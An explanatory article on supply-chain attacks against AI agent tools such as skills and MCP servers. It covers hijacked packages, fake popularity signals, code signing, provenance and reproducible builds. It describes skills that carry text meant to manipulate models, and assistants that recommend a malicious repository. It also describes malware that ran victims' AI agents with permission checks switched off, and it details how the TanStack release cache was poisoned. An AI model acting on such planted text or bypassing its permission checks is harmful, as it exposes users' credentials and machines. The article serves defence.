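Island also asked three assistants to find tools, without giving them any links. It sent Gemini and ChatGPT the same request, "give me a free walmart mcp server link". Gemini listed a malicious repository first, and ChatGPT gave three options and called the same repository the best place to start. That repository had five stars. The attackers hadn't needed to buy popularity, perhaps because few other projects matched such a specific request.

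When asked for a skill for writing cinematic prompts, Claude Code found one harmless repository and one malicious one. It recommended the harmless one, but in one run it also offered the malicious one as an alternative and repeated that repository's instructions, which included clicking through a Windows security warning. In other runs, it looked more closely at the malicious repository, noticed its suspicious contents and refused to recommend it.

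These few examples show that assistants can pass on malware, but not how often they do. Island doesn't give the model versions or the number of runs, and it sells protection, so it has reason to choose striking examples. None of the assistants installed anything in these tests, and a person would still have had to download and run the file.

### Can an agent do better by reading the files?

Claude Code's refusals suggest that an agent's main advantage over a person could be its ability to read all of a skill's files in a few seconds. Most people won't read them before installing the skill. Island notes that a genuine skill or MCP server consists of source code with a manifest, while the FakeGit packages for Windows held a launcher, a renamed program and malicious code disguised as a text file. An agent that opened such a package could notice the difference regardless of its star count. It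 could also read the command hidden 180 lines into `better-polymarket`, which few users would have found.

Reading the files has drawbacks, though. When an agent picks from search results, it may see only names, short descriptions and scores unless it takes an extra step. Opening the files also exposes it to whatever the attacker wrote, and nearly all the skills that Snyk confirmed as malicious contained text designed to manipulate the model. Files that are harmless when the agent reads them can still lead it to something different later. AIR, for example, changed the web page its skill relied on after the reviewers had approved the skill.

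More capable models may judge these signals better. They followed the crowd less in the music experiment, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was less swayed by praise than the other models in Wang's comparison. But capability doesn't protect an agent from a false number that it has good reason to take seriously. In the shopping experiment by Cherep and colleagues, ratings had the most influence on o3 and o4-mini, which reason before they answer. If a model has no way to tell that a rating is fake, reasoning for longer may only make it choose the falsely rated product more consistently.

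User instructions can help. When Cherep and colleagues told agents that the user didn't trust expert recommendations, the effect of the added claims almost disappeared. A more general warning did much less. Wang told five models that some tools were commercial partners, and only Claude picked the advertised tool less often, by 12 points. The difference may be that the first instruction specified which signal to ignore, while the second left the agent to work out which tools the warning applied to. A user who wants an agent to ignore download counts should probably mention them specifically.

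None of these experiments includes the strongest models released in the autumn of 2026. The newest models tested include GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the shopping studies used models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models could well resist praise and crowds better, but they could also rely on ratings even more, as o3 and o4-mini did.

The experiments also gave agents little chance to benefit from their main advantage, reading a tool's files. In Wang's study, the models saw only descriptions. Saha and colleagues' agents could open the skills, but the files were identical apart from one sentence, so reading them couldn't reveal a better choice. A fairer test would have an agent choose between a popular skill with harmful code and an obscure one that does the same job safely, and let it open both.

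## What happens when a trusted publisher's account is stolen or its owner turns?

An attacker who takes control of an established name doesn't need fake stars or downloads to make a tool look widely used, because the downloads are real and the publisher behaved well for years. That record is evidence only about the person who earned it, and it is of little use to users once somebody else can publish under the name or the owner's intentions change.

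Fear of losing a good name doesn't restrain a thief either, because the owner bears the loss. In terms of the earlier model, the name's future value *V* is zero for the thief, while the gain *G* includes access to every machine that already trusts the name. The value that motivates the owner to behave well therefore also makes the name worth stealing.

Attackers get control of a trusted name by stealing the account or an access token, persuading the owner to hand over the project, earning a good record themselves before abusing it, or claiming a name that its owner gave up or never registered.

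### Stolen accounts and tokens

On 31 March 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions of axios, a JavaScript library for making web requests. The first went live at 00:21 UTC and both were gone by 03:15, according to VPN Central's *Axios npm compromise traced to targeted social engineering attack, maintainer says*. About 174,000 other npm packages depend on axios, according to Datadog Security Labs, so an agent tool can include it without its users knowing. According to the lead maintainer's post-mortem, quoted by Openwall (2026), the attacker had used impersonation, a fake Slack workspace and a Microsoft Teams meeting to get remote-control malware onto his PC, which gave access to his npm credentials. Techzine's *Axios supply chain attack victim posts postmortem to prevent a repeat* attributes the attack to a North Korean group, UNC1069.

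A week earlier, attackers had hijacked LiteLLM, a Python package that lets programs call many language models through one interface. Agent frameworks and MCP servers often include it. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the breach to Trivy, a security scanner the project ran in its build process. Attackers had compromised Trivy and apparently used it to steal LiteLLM's publishing credentials. They then uploaded two versions of LiteLLM that collected passwords, cloud keys and database logins.

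LiteLLM says that PyPI quarantined the two versions after about 40 minutes. But the security firm Integrity360 puts the discovery later, at 69 minutes after the first upload, when a bug in the malware crashed a system at the company FutureSearch. Without that bug, discovery could have taken much longer.

On 18 May 2026, an attacker published a malicious version of Nx Console, an extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code. A week earlier, a contributor had installed a release of a hijacked TanStack package, and it stole a token that let the attacker act as the contributor on GitHub. The attacker used the token to publish the bad version, which passed Microsoft's automated checks. Jack Hsu explains in *Postmortem* that a maintainer received a routine email announcing a new version, wasn't expecting one, and withdrew the release 17 minutes after the upload. Open VSX, another marketplace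 that carried the extension, sends no such email, and the bad version stayed there for 36 minutes.

Microsoft counted 28 installs of the compromised Nx Console extension and Open VSX counted 41 downloads, but Nx's analytics recorded about 6,000 activations. Activations should outnumber installs, because the extension can start many times on one machine. Nx also suspects that Microsoft's figure leaves out updates. If so, it misses the people most at risk, who already trusted the extension and received the new version automatically. Halting Problems' *Nx Console VS Code Extension Compromise* links the attack to the theft of about 3,800 internal GitHub repositories. Nx's account doesn't mention the theft, but a few victims with wide access could explain it.

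LiteLLM lost control of its releases again in October. In May, a master key for the company's agent platform had ended up in a public repository. Staff noticed and marked the key for cancellation but never cancelled it, according to *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026). (This is Mateo Wang of LiteLLM, not the Wang who tested tool descriptions.) On 10 October, an attacker used the key to enter the platform, which held a GitHub token belonging to the organisation's owner. The attacker then used that token to steal two engineers' tokens.

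On 21 October, the attacker pointed the release process at a lookalike repository, `Berri-AI/litellm` instead of `BerriAI/litellm`, and published version 1.107.0 at about 11:40 UTC. A researcher at the security company Upwind reported the release 27 minutes later, according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026). LiteLLM learned of it shortly before 13:00, and PyPI blocked it at 13:23.

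### Few hijackings, many victims

Gile (2026), in *npm Account Takeovers are a Growing Malware Trend*, calls takeovers "a minute percentage" of malware attacks but doesn't give the percentage. Gile's employer, the security company Endor Labs, confirmed 1,241 malicious npm packages in 2025, 15.3 times as many as in 2024, and only 18 on PyPI. These counts can't include all malware, because Montaruli and colleagues found 210 malicious packages among PyPI uploads from late 2024 alone. Endor Labs' counts may be mostly of hijacked packages, since one campaign, Shai-Hulud, hijacked 187 npm packages in September 2025 and 492 in November. Together these would be more than half of the npm total.

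Of the compromised npm packages, 31.6% had over 1,000 monthly downloads, 13.9% had over 10,000 and 4.6% had over 100,000. Unlike a malicious package published under a new name, a hijacked package already has users. Many update automatically, and others receive the package because something else they use depends on it.

A malicious release of a popular package can be downloaded many times within hours. *Axios compromised* (Meenakshi S L and Raj, Endor Labs, 2026) puts axios at over 400 million downloads a month, though published figures range from 3 million to 300 million a week. At the Endor Labs rate, people and machines would download about 1.6 million copies in the three hours the malware was available. *Malicious LiteLLM versions linked to TeamPCP supply chain attack* (Paganini, 2026) puts LiteLLM at over 95 million downloads a month, or about 88,000 in 40 minutes. The true number of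 victims must be smaller, because many projects ask for a fixed older version.

Hijacking a popular package doesn't always cause much harm. In September 2025, attackers hijacked up to 28 packages, including `chalk` and `debug`, which have billions of weekly downloads between them. Their malware redirected cryptocurrency payments in web browsers and stole an estimated $500 to $1,000. Attackers who steal passwords have done far more damage. In August 2025, malware in hijacked versions of the Nx build tool ran the victims' own AI agents, with permission checks switched off, to search for secrets. It affected over 370 companies within eight hours. Shai-Hulud also used each victim's publishing rights to infect more packages.

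### Better logins and second approvals

The `chalk` and `debug` attack began with an email to their maintainer from `npmjs.help`, a domain the attackers had registered three days earlier. The maintainer entered his password and one-time code on a fake login page, and the attackers immediately used them on the real site. A hardware security key or passkey would have stopped this because it works only at the genuine web address. It probably wouldn't have stopped the axios attacker, who controlled the maintainer's PC. It also wouldn't have helped LiteLLM in October or Nx Console, because GitHub had issued the stolen tokens after a successful login and anyone holding one could use it without logging in again.

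Short-lived credentials address the stolen-token problem. Under trusted publishing, which npm introduced in July 2025, a registry accepts releases from a named build process that gets a temporary credential, so nobody needs to store a permanent one. npm also cancelled its long-lived tokens that December. Gile argues that this would have prevented the second wave of Shai-Hulud, which used credentials stolen two months earlier. But maintainers could still create tokens that lasted 90 days.

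The axios project already used trusted publishing for its legitimate 1.14.0 release, but the attacker published from the maintainer's account and npm accepted the release. Trusted publishing therefore protects a package only if the registry refuses releases published any other way. Even then, it can't help if the attacker controls the build process, as happened at LiteLLM in October.

A rule that two people must approve each release should stop a thief with one account. Nx Console had no such rule, though Nx's main projects did, and Nx added it afterwards. LiteLLM had one in October, but the attacker started the release with one engineer's token and approved it with another's. This was in effect a small Sybil attack, because one person used two accounts to satisfy a rule meant to require two people.

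LiteLLM normally required approval from an account locked to a physical device in its office. It had relaxed that requirement the same week to release fixes faster. Wang concedes that the attacker, who also had the owner's token, could have removed the rule anyway. Two-person approval is much stronger if the second person must confirm on a separate device and no single account can turn off the requirement.

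### Projects that change hands

Maintainers also give control away. In 2018, the maintainer of `event-stream`, an npm package with around two million weekly downloads, no longer used it and gave publishing rights to a volunteer who had offered to help. The volunteer added a component designed to steal cryptocurrency from users of one wallet program, and nobody noticed for more than a month. The package kept its name and download count when it changed hands, so its record gave users no warning.

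In July 2025, attackers who had hijacked the account of a former maintainer of `is`, a small JavaScript library, posed as npm support staff. They told the current maintainer that npm had removed the account for lacking two-factor login, and he restored its publishing rights. The attackers released malicious versions at 09:30 UTC on 19 July. Users began reporting odd behaviour at 11:00, and npm removed the versions at 18:00. Stronger login on the current maintainer's account would not have helped, because he made the change himself.

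Users can end up in the same position when an owner sells a project, and the buyer of a free skill may have no way to recover the price except by exploiting its users.

### Patient newcomers

Some attackers build a trusted record themselves. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years contributing useful work to xz Utils, compression software found on most Linux systems, and became one of its maintainers. In February 2024, Jia Tan released a version with a hidden backdoor. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, reported it on 29 March, about five weeks later, after noticing that remote logins were taking half a second too long. By then it had reached mostly test versions of Linux distributions.

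The developer of the npm package `postmark-mcp` turned it malicious much sooner. The package was an MCP server that let agents send email through Postmark, an email service. Its first 15 versions worked properly, but version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a blind copy of every email, including any password resets and invoices, to the developer's own server. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) dates the first version to 15 September 2025, and ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates version 1.0.16 to 17 September. The developer therefore published the 15 clean versions in two days, although Koi, which discovered the attack, describes a tool that can be legitimate for months before it turns malicious.

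A long list of versions can therefore be misleading, but the package's age would have been a useful warning. Koi guessed that the malware affected about 300 organisations, assuming that a fifth of its 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use. ThaiCERT gives a total of 1,643 downloads, which axios gets in about eleven seconds at its average rate. Some of the 1,643 probably came from automated scanners and mirrors.

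Attackers have since used the same approach with skills, on a larger scale. They copied genuine skills for two popular AI tools, Paperclip and Browser Use, and published them under similar names. According to Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, the Paperclip copies collected installs on skills.sh while they were still harmless. The attackers added malware on 11 July 2026, and the skills kept trending for the rest of the month. By 2 August, their combined install count was over 1.7 million.

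That count includes repeat installs by the same users, according to Zenity Labs, and installs from before 11 July, so it isn't the number of victims. The owners of skills.sh and GitHub removed the skills within 12 hours of Zenity's report, according to The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale*. Zenity (2026) describes another malicious skill that went undetected for several months, gathered more than 250,000 installs and became one of a registry's top 150 skills. Zenity sells agent security and published these findings alongside a new scanning service, so its choice of examples may favour threats that its product can find.

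### Names that somebody else can claim

A stranger can also take over a name that its owner has given up or let expire. The 121 vulnerable skills that Holzbauer and colleagues found pointed to GitHub repositories that a stranger could have taken over. This can happen when a user changes or deletes an account name and somebody else registers the old one, so that existing links lead to the new owner. The researchers counted vulnerable skills, not attacks, but attackers have exploited a similar gap on PyPI. In May 2022, someone registered the expired domain used in the email address of the maintainer of `ctx`, a Python package. The attacker could then receive the account's password-reset email, and replaced the package with a version that stole credentials and stayed available for about ten days.

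An attacker can sometimes take a company's product name in a registry because the company never registered it. Postmark says it had not published its MCP server on npm, so anyone could register `postmark-mcp` there. The attacker copied the code from Postmark's genuine GitHub repository, so the package was useful and convincing. A company can easily prevent this by registering its product names in each major registry, even if it has nothing to publish yet. Attackers already reserve names in advance. Zenity investigated a package that one malicious skill instructed agents to install and found hundreds of empty package names that had been reserved, apparently for later use.

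### Waiting before installing a new version

Most of the hijacked releases disappeared within hours, so users could have avoided them by waiting. Package managers, the programs that download and install software components, can now enforce a wait. *Cool down before you install* (Shibata, 2026) describes a setting for Ruby packages that makes the package manager skip any version that has been public for less than a chosen number of days and pick an older one. *Package Manager Trends* (Nesbitt, 2026) found that more package tools added a waiting period than any other feature between May and early September 2026.

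| Attack | How the attacker got the name | Time from malicious release to removal or block |
|---|---|---|
| Nx Console, May 2026 | Stolen token | 17 minutes on one marketplace, 36 on the other |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Stolen credentials | About 40 minutes, by LiteLLM's account |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Stolen tokens | 1 hour 43 minutes on PyPI |
| axios, March 2026 | Stolen account | 2 hours 54 minutes |
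| `is`, July 2025 | Rights restored to a hijacked account | 8 hours 30 minutes |
| `postmark-mcp`, September 2025 | Patient newcomer using an unclaimed name | Up to 8 days |
| `ctx`, May 2022 | Expired domain | About 10 days |
| Cloned Paperclip skills, July 2026 | Patient newcomer | About three weeks or more |
| xz Utils, 2024 | Patient newcomer | About five weeks |

A one-day wait would have been enough for the first five attacks, which all used existing names with many users. Three days would be a safer minimum, since Gile mentions malicious versions that lasted 48 to 72 hours. A seven-day wait would have let version 1.0.16 of `postmark-mcp` through on 24 September, a day before Snyk found the package gone. No wait short enough for most people to tolerate would have stopped the xz backdoor.

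These times may make waiting look better than it is, because the table includes only discovered attacks. The packages that were cleaned up fastest also had many users who could notice trouble, which a skill with a hundred users lacks. Popularity therefore offers some protection, but only to people who install a new version late.

If everyone waited before installing new releases, there would be fewer early users to notice problems. The crash at FutureSearch happened only because someone had installed the new LiteLLM. But other discoveries didn't need a victim. An email alerted Nx, and Koi's scanner flagged `postmark-mcp` because its behaviour had changed between versions. Attackers could also make their malware lie dormant until the waiting period ends. Scanners that read the code could still catch it, but anyone who relies on seeing harm would miss it.

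The main objection to waiting is that it also delays urgent security fixes. A published fix can show attackers where the flaw is, so users who wait may be most exposed during those days. According to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026), Dependabot, its tool for proposing updates, now waits three days before suggesting an ordinary new version but suggests security updates immediately. Nesbitt says that two other tools, Renovate and Hex, can also lift the wait when a security advisory is published.

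This answers most of the objection, but a security fix that nobody has labelled as one still has to wait. A thief who controls a project might also exploit the exemption by announcing a false vulnerability so that users rush to install the malicious "fix". A tool should therefore lift the wait only for advisories that someone outside the project has reviewed.

Delaying ordinary updates seems to cause little inconvenience. In *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old*, Jurković (2026) describes setting up a seven-day wait for one company's npm and PyPI packages. The wait blocked 71 downloads in the first twelve days, about six a day, and those that Jurković checked were normal releases. These figures cover one company for less than two weeks and don't measure how many attacks the wait prevented.

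Waiting also fails if the package manager ignores the waiting-period setting. The Nx contributor picked up the malicious TanStack package 77 minutes after it was published, in a project configured to wait seven days. The project used an old version of the package manager pnpm, which didn't recognise the setting and skipped it without a warning. The newest versions of npm and pnpm stop with an error when they find a setting they don't recognise. PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old, according to SC Media's *GitHub and PyPI implement new security measures against supply-chain attacks* (2026). This prevents an attacker from adding malware to a release that has already passed everyone's waiting period, though there are no confirmed cases of this on PyPI.

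Agent tools often lack a dated release from which to start a waiting period. Whoever controls a remote MCP server, a web page that a skill reads, or the GitHub repository behind a skills.sh listing can change it at any time without publishing a new version. Waiting works better for local MCP servers distributed through npm or PyPI, and it could work on ClawHub, which keeps a record of published versions. To work against the cloned Paperclip skills, the waiting period would have had to restart on 11 July, when the attackers changed the files, and last at least three weeks.

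## What do code signing and reproducible builds prove?

Waiting a few days before installing a new version helps only if the files don't change in the meantime. Cryptographic checks can confirm that the files haven't changed, and some can also show who released them and how. These checks are run on the files, so buying stars or downloads doesn't help an attacker pass them. An attacker who gets inside a publisher's release process can still pass many of them, as one did with the TanStack libraries in May 2026.

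### Hashes and version pinning

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. The most common one, SHA-256, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always has the same hash, and changing one comma produces a completely different hash. An attacker would have to try about 2^256 (roughly 10^77) files to make a malicious one with the same hash as a particular harmless file. At 10^18 files a second, that would take about 10^59 seconds, and the universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old.

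A hash identifies one exact set of files. A user who reviews a skill and records its hash can detect any later change by computing the hash again. The hash doesn't show who wrote the files or whether they are safe, so its usefulness depends on how good the review was.

Version pinning relies on the same idea. A project can specify an exact version of a component, and most package managers can write a lockfile that lists the exact version and hash of everything they installed. On 19 May 2026, an attacker using a hijacked npm account published malicious versions of `echarts-for-react`, a charting component with 3.8 million monthly downloads. According to SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud Strikes Again*, npm's "latest" label still pointed to the clean version 3.0.6. But many projects specify `^3.0.6`, which means 3.0.6 or any later version below 4.0.0, and npm installed the malicious 3.2.7 on their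 next fresh install. Projects that installed from a lockfile listing 3.0.6 were safe.

Pinning also keeps old security flaws in place until somebody updates the pin, and it protects only what the user has pinned. If a pinned skill includes an instruction to install the newest version of some package, that package can still change.

A hash can also be misleading when it appears next to a trusted name. In 630 of the 637 malicious versions that SafeDep counted, the attacker had added a dependency on a commit (a saved change, identified by its hash) in `antvis/G2`, a genuine charting project on GitHub. Nobody at the project had approved that commit. GitHub stores a project and its forks (copies by other users) together, so anyone can add a commit to a fork and GitHub will serve it under the original project's address. The attacker also listed a real maintainer as the commit's author. npm fetched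 exactly the files that the hash specified, but the project name beside it didn't show who had written them.

### Signatures and signed malware

A publisher who signs files first creates two matching keys, keeps the private one and gives out the public one. Signing software uses the private key and the file's hash to make a digital signature, which anyone can check with the public key. A valid signature shows that somebody with the private key signed that exact file.

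A valid signature shows nothing about the signer's intentions. For example, machines infected with the malware from 19 May 2026 search GitHub every hour for commands hidden in commit messages, and they run only those signed with the attackers' key. This stops other criminals from taking over the machines.

Users also need to know whose key it is. For desktop software, a company called a certificate authority checks a publisher's identity and issues a certificate that ties the public key to the publisher's name. The publisher must then keep the private key secret for years, and some have failed. Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010 that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, included drivers signed with keys stolen from the hardware companies Realtek and JMicron.

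Attackers don't need a publisher's signing key if they can get the publisher to sign their malware. In 2020, attackers inside the build system of SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software, added a backdoor to updates before the company signed them. Fewer than 18,000 customers installed the compromised updates, which had valid signatures.

### Signing without a permanent key

Sigstore, a free signing service that npm and PyPI use, lets publishers sign software without storing a key. Suppose TanStack, which makes popular JavaScript libraries for web applications, releases a package through GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running automated jobs.

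1. The release job asks GitHub for an identity token, a signed and short-lived statement of the repository, workflow file and branch that the job is running from. A person signing by hand would log in with an account such as Google or GitHub instead.
2. Signing software inside the job creates a new pair of keys.
3. The software sends the public key and the identity token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the key to that job for ten minutes.
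4. The software signs the package's hash and discards the private key.
5. Sigstore's public log, Rekor, records the signature and certificate with the time. Rekor's design makes it possible to detect any later change to an old entry.

Someone can still check the package's signature a year later, after the certificate has expired, because the log shows that the signature was made during the ten minutes when the certificate was valid. An attacker who breaks in the next day finds no key to steal. Publishers can also watch the log for signatures they didn't make.

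npm's trusted publishing accepts the same kind of identity token in exchange for permission to publish, so anyone who steals the token while the job is running can both publish a package and sign it.

### Provenance and the identity to expect

A provenance attestation is a signed statement that lists a package's hash, the source repository and commit it came from, and the system that built it. The SLSA project (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines a standard format for these statements and a set of levels for the systems that produce them.

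SLSA Build Level 1 requires only that provenance exist. Level 2 requires a hosted build service that signs the provenance. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds, so that no build can reach the signing key or influence another. According to SLSA (2026), npm's provenance reaches Level 2.

Valid provenance doesn't show that the right party built a package. Anyone with a GitHub account can build malware in their own repository and receive accurate provenance for it. The developer of the malicious `postmark-mcp` package could have done this, but the attestation would have named the developer's repository, because only Postmark's own build jobs could have produced one that named Postmark's. A user would have noticed the difference only if they knew which repository to expect.

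A verifier has to learn which signer to expect from somewhere outside the package, such as the company's website. Sigstore's command-line program, cosign, requires users to enter the signer they expect. The comparison also has to be exact. One attacker who hijacked LiteLLM used a repository under `Berri-AI`, which a person could easily mistake for the genuine `BerriAI`.

Software can also compare a new release with the package's earlier ones. Version 1.14.0 of axios had provenance because trusted publishing attaches it automatically, but the hijacked release that followed did not. The package manager pnpm has an optional setting that rejects a version with weaker evidence of origin than earlier ones, and it should have blocked the hijacked release. Such checks make provenance useful even though malware can have it too.

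Adventures in Nodeland, a newsletter about the Node.js programming platform, argues that provenance is worse than useless once attackers take over a publisher's identity, because it makes the malware look trustworthy. The criticism is fair for green badges, and for the TanStack case in particular. But an attacker who steals only a password or an npm token can't produce the project's normal provenance, so a verifier that requires it will block the release.

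### How the TanStack packages got valid provenance

Tanner Linsley's postmortem for TanStack (2026) describes how an attacker published malware through the project's own release process on 11 May 2026. TanStack had an automated job that measured how much each proposed change would add to the size of its libraries. GitHub normally waits for a maintainer's approval before running jobs on a newcomer's proposal, but TanStack used a trigger that let this job run without approval and with access to the project's cache, a store of downloaded components that GitHub keeps to speed up later jobs.

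The attacker proposed a change at about 10:49 UTC, and the job ran the code in it. That code put malicious files into the cache. At 11:31 the attacker reset the proposal to contain no changes, then closed it, but the poisoned cache stayed in place.

At 19:15 a maintainer accepted an unrelated fix from another contributor, which started the release job. The job loaded the poisoned cache, and the malware in it found the identity token in the memory of the program running the job. At 19:20 the malware published directly to npm. It did the same at 19:26 from a second release job, started by another accepted fix. In six minutes, the attacker released 84 malicious versions of 42 packages.

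An advisory on GitLab confirms that the malicious releases used the project's genuine trusted-publishing arrangement and that the publishing workflow was unmodified. Nobody had stolen an npm password. According to SLSA, the attestations correctly named the repository, the workflow file and the main branch. A user who checked for exactly the right publisher would therefore have accepted the malware.

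Several reports described the packages as having Level 3 provenance. SLSA disputes this because Level 3 requires that one build cannot put false entries in another's cache and that builds cannot access the signing identity. TanStack's setup met neither requirement. SLSA concludes that a true Level 3 system would have prevented this attack. SLSA has an interest in defending its own standard, but the conclusion follows from the definition. On GitHub, projects can reach Level 3 by having a shared workflow do the build. Users then have to trust whoever controls that workflow, rather than each project's developers.

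The malware had broken the project's tests, so both release jobs failed and skipped their normal publishing step, yet new packages appeared on npm. This was visible at the time, and according to SLSA, an alert for packages published by failed jobs would have caught it within minutes. But the usual tools for checking provenance ignore whether a job succeeded. Linsley warns that an attacker who left the tests working could have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

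An outside researcher reported the malware at about 19:50. TanStack couldn't withdraw the releases itself, because npm doesn't let publishers remove a package that others depend on. The Nx contributor whose token later led to the Nx Console attack installed a TanStack package 77 minutes after its release and more than 45 minutes after the public report.

### The packages of 19 May

Eight days later, an attacker used the npm account `atool` to publish malicious versions of more than 300 packages, many of them from AntV, a set of charting tools from Alibaba. Security firms attribute both attacks to a group called TeamPCP, and the malware belongs to the same family. This time the attacker had taken over a maintainer's account, so they didn't need to manipulate the project's release job as in the TanStack attack.

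VentureBeat reported that 633 malicious versions passed Sigstore's checks that day, but that number looks like a count of all the malicious versions. SafeDep counted 637 in total, and *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) gives 639, citing three security companies. Hartman also reports that Endor Labs saw Sigstore badges on only 42 of the packages.

It is unclear how those 42 got their badges. Hartman calls the badges fakes displayed by npm's website, but SafeDep found working Sigstore code in the malware. When the malware runs inside an automated build job, it can request that job's identity token, get a certificate from Fulcio, sign a package and add the signature to Rekor's log. A signature made this way would be genuine. Endor Labs told The Hacker News that the certificate identifies the build job whose token the malware used, and that this "does not prove the build was authorized".

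If the malware signed AntV packages from an unrelated victim's build job, the provenance would have named the wrong repository. A check for the expected repository would have rejected the packages, but a user who looked only for a badge would have accepted them. In the TanStack case, the provenance named the right repository, so even a careful check would have passed.

Hartman advises against treating Sigstore or verified-publisher badges as signs of safety at installation. The malicious Nx Console extension had a verified-publisher badge because its publisher was genuine, even though the release wasn't. Afterwards, GitHub, which owns npm, cancelled about 61,000 npm tokens that could publish packages without two-factor login.

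The attack also reached agent tools. *Shai-Hulud* (Likhith, 2026) lists four MCP servers, including `mcp-echarts` and `@antv/mcp-server-chart`, and a package of chart-making skills among the affected packages. The malware also added a hook to Claude Code's settings so that it would run again each time the user started a session.

### Reproducible builds and independent rebuilding

Provenance identifies the system that built a package. It can be accurate even when the package is malicious, as the TanStack packages show. To test the package itself, someone else can build it from the published source code on a separate system and compare the result with the published package. If the build is reproducible, the files should be identical bit for bit.

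Many builds fail this test without any tampering, because they include the current date, list files in a different order or use a different version of a compiler. Benedetti, Solarin and colleagues tested 4,000 packages from each of six software ecosystems in *An Empirical Study on Reproducible Packaging in Open-Source Ecosystems* (2025). All the sampled packages from npm and from Cargo, Rust's registry, were reproducible, but most Python packages and almost all packages from Java's Maven and Ruby's RubyGems were not. Most of the causes were in the packaging tools, so a few changes to those tools could fix nearly all the packages. These rates measure how often repeated builds match. Matching a package already on a registry can be harder, because the rebuilder must also work out which commands and tool versions the publisher used.

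Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025) compared rebuilds with existing packages using Nix, a package system that records all of a build's inputs. They rebuilt about 710,000 packages from past versions of Nix's collection. Between 69% and 91% matched exactly, and the rate rose over time. Build dates stored in the files caused about 15% of the mismatches.

Google's OSS Rebuild, introduced in July 2025, rebuilds packages from npm, PyPI and Cargo's registry without their publishers' help. It works out how to build each package, runs the build on Google's infrastructure, removes harmless differences such as archive timestamps, and compares the result with the published package. If they match, it publishes its own signed provenance. Missing provenance isn't evidence of malware, since the service may not have tried the package or may have failed to work out its build.

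Other companies distribute their own rebuilt copies, so users never install the publisher's. Chainguard's *Mini Shai-Hulud npm Attack* (2026) describes a repository that builds packages from source and omits scripts that run at installation. Omitting them would also have disabled the script that started the malware in the AntV packages. Chainguard sells this service, and its customers have to trust Chainguard's build system instead of each publisher's.

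### Would a rebuild have exposed the TanStack malware?

Rebuilding the TanStack releases from their source commit would almost certainly have exposed the tampering. The attestations pointed to the project's main branch, which never contained the attacker's code. That code was in a fork, the closed proposal and the poisoned cache.

The published packages, however, contained a 2.3 MB file named `router_init.js` and a new optional dependency, `@tanstack/setup`, that were missing from the source. The dependency made npm fetch and run the attacker's code from GitHub. A clean rebuild would have produced neither addition, and SLSA also concludes that it wouldn't have matched the published packages. Even if the TanStack builds weren't exactly reproducible, a large extra file and an added dependency are easy to distinguish from harmless differences such as a changed timestamp.

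The rebuild would have to start without TanStack's cache, since the same poisoned files might reproduce the malware. It would also have to finish before users installed the package. The outside researcher found the malware in about half an hour, so a slower rebuild would have helped only if the registry or the user's package manager held the release until the comparison was done. Rebuilding would be most useful against the more careful attacker Linsley describes. That attacker could have kept the tests working and let the normal publishing step run, but the package would still have differed from its source.

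Rebuilding would probably have exposed the AntV malware too. Each malicious version added a script and a payload of about 500 KB. If a version had no provenance, a rebuilder would have had to find the matching source another way, such as by a label on a commit. But a new version with no matching change in the source is itself suspicious, especially for `jest-canvas-mock` and `size-sensor`. According to VentureBeat, these two separate packages from the same npm account hadn't been updated in over three years.

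If the malicious code is in the source, though, a rebuild will reproduce it. If the TanStack attacker had persuaded a maintainer to accept the change, every rebuild would have matched the malicious package. A rebuild of `postmark-mcp` would also have matched if its developer had put the line that copied users' emails into the public repository that the package named. Rebuilding forces an attacker to leave the code where others can read it, but someone still has to read it.

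The xz backdoor was split between the released archive and the project's public repository. The archive contained a build script that was missing from the repository, and comparing the two would have revealed it. But the backdoor itself was in the repository, disguised as test data. An attacker who also put the script in the repository could have passed the comparison.

SLSA's latest specification, version 1.2, is meant to cover some of this gap. Its new Source Track sets levels for how well a project protects and records changes to its source code. A user's software could then refuse a package unless, for example, there is evidence that a second person reviewed the change. This helps against a hijacked account, but it would have done little against Jia Tan, a maintainer of xz, if the reviewers missed what the test files contained.

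### What each kind of agent tool allows

How much of this applies to an agent tool depends on whether the user receives files and whether somebody built them.

| Agent tool | What a hash can cover | Provenance | Independent rebuild | What can still change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill with text only | The whole folder | A signed record of the source commit is enough | Nothing to build | Web pages that the skill tells the agent to read |
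| Skill with scripts or dependencies | The folder, plus any pinned dependencies | Useful for the dependencies too | Only for the dependencies | Unpinned packages, other skills, online services |
| Local MCP server from npm or PyPI | The whole package | Yes | Yes | Unpinned dependencies, online services |
| Remote MCP server | The functions' names and descriptions | Usually nothing the user can check | No | Everything behind the descriptions |

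A text-only skill is the simplest case because its source files are also the finished product, so a hash recorded at the time of review covers everything in the folder. The hash protects users only if someone checks it. GitLab's *GHSA-3vvq-q2qc-7rmp* (2026), a security advisory from 9 April, reports that OpenClaw could install plugin archives from ClawHub without enforcing a check against their recorded hashes. Anyone able to alter an archive on its way to a user could have replaced its contents. The advisory rates the flaw medium severity, and OpenClaw fixed it in version 2026.4.8.

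Most skills also lack the information that would let a user refer to an exact version. Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Skills Are Not Islands*, downloaded 1,434,046 skills that the marketplace SkillsMP listed on 6 June 2026. Only 20.12% had a version field, although almost all had a name and a description. Names don't identify skills reliably either, because 58.73% of the skills shared a name with at least one other, and nearly all the shared names belonged to skills with different contents.

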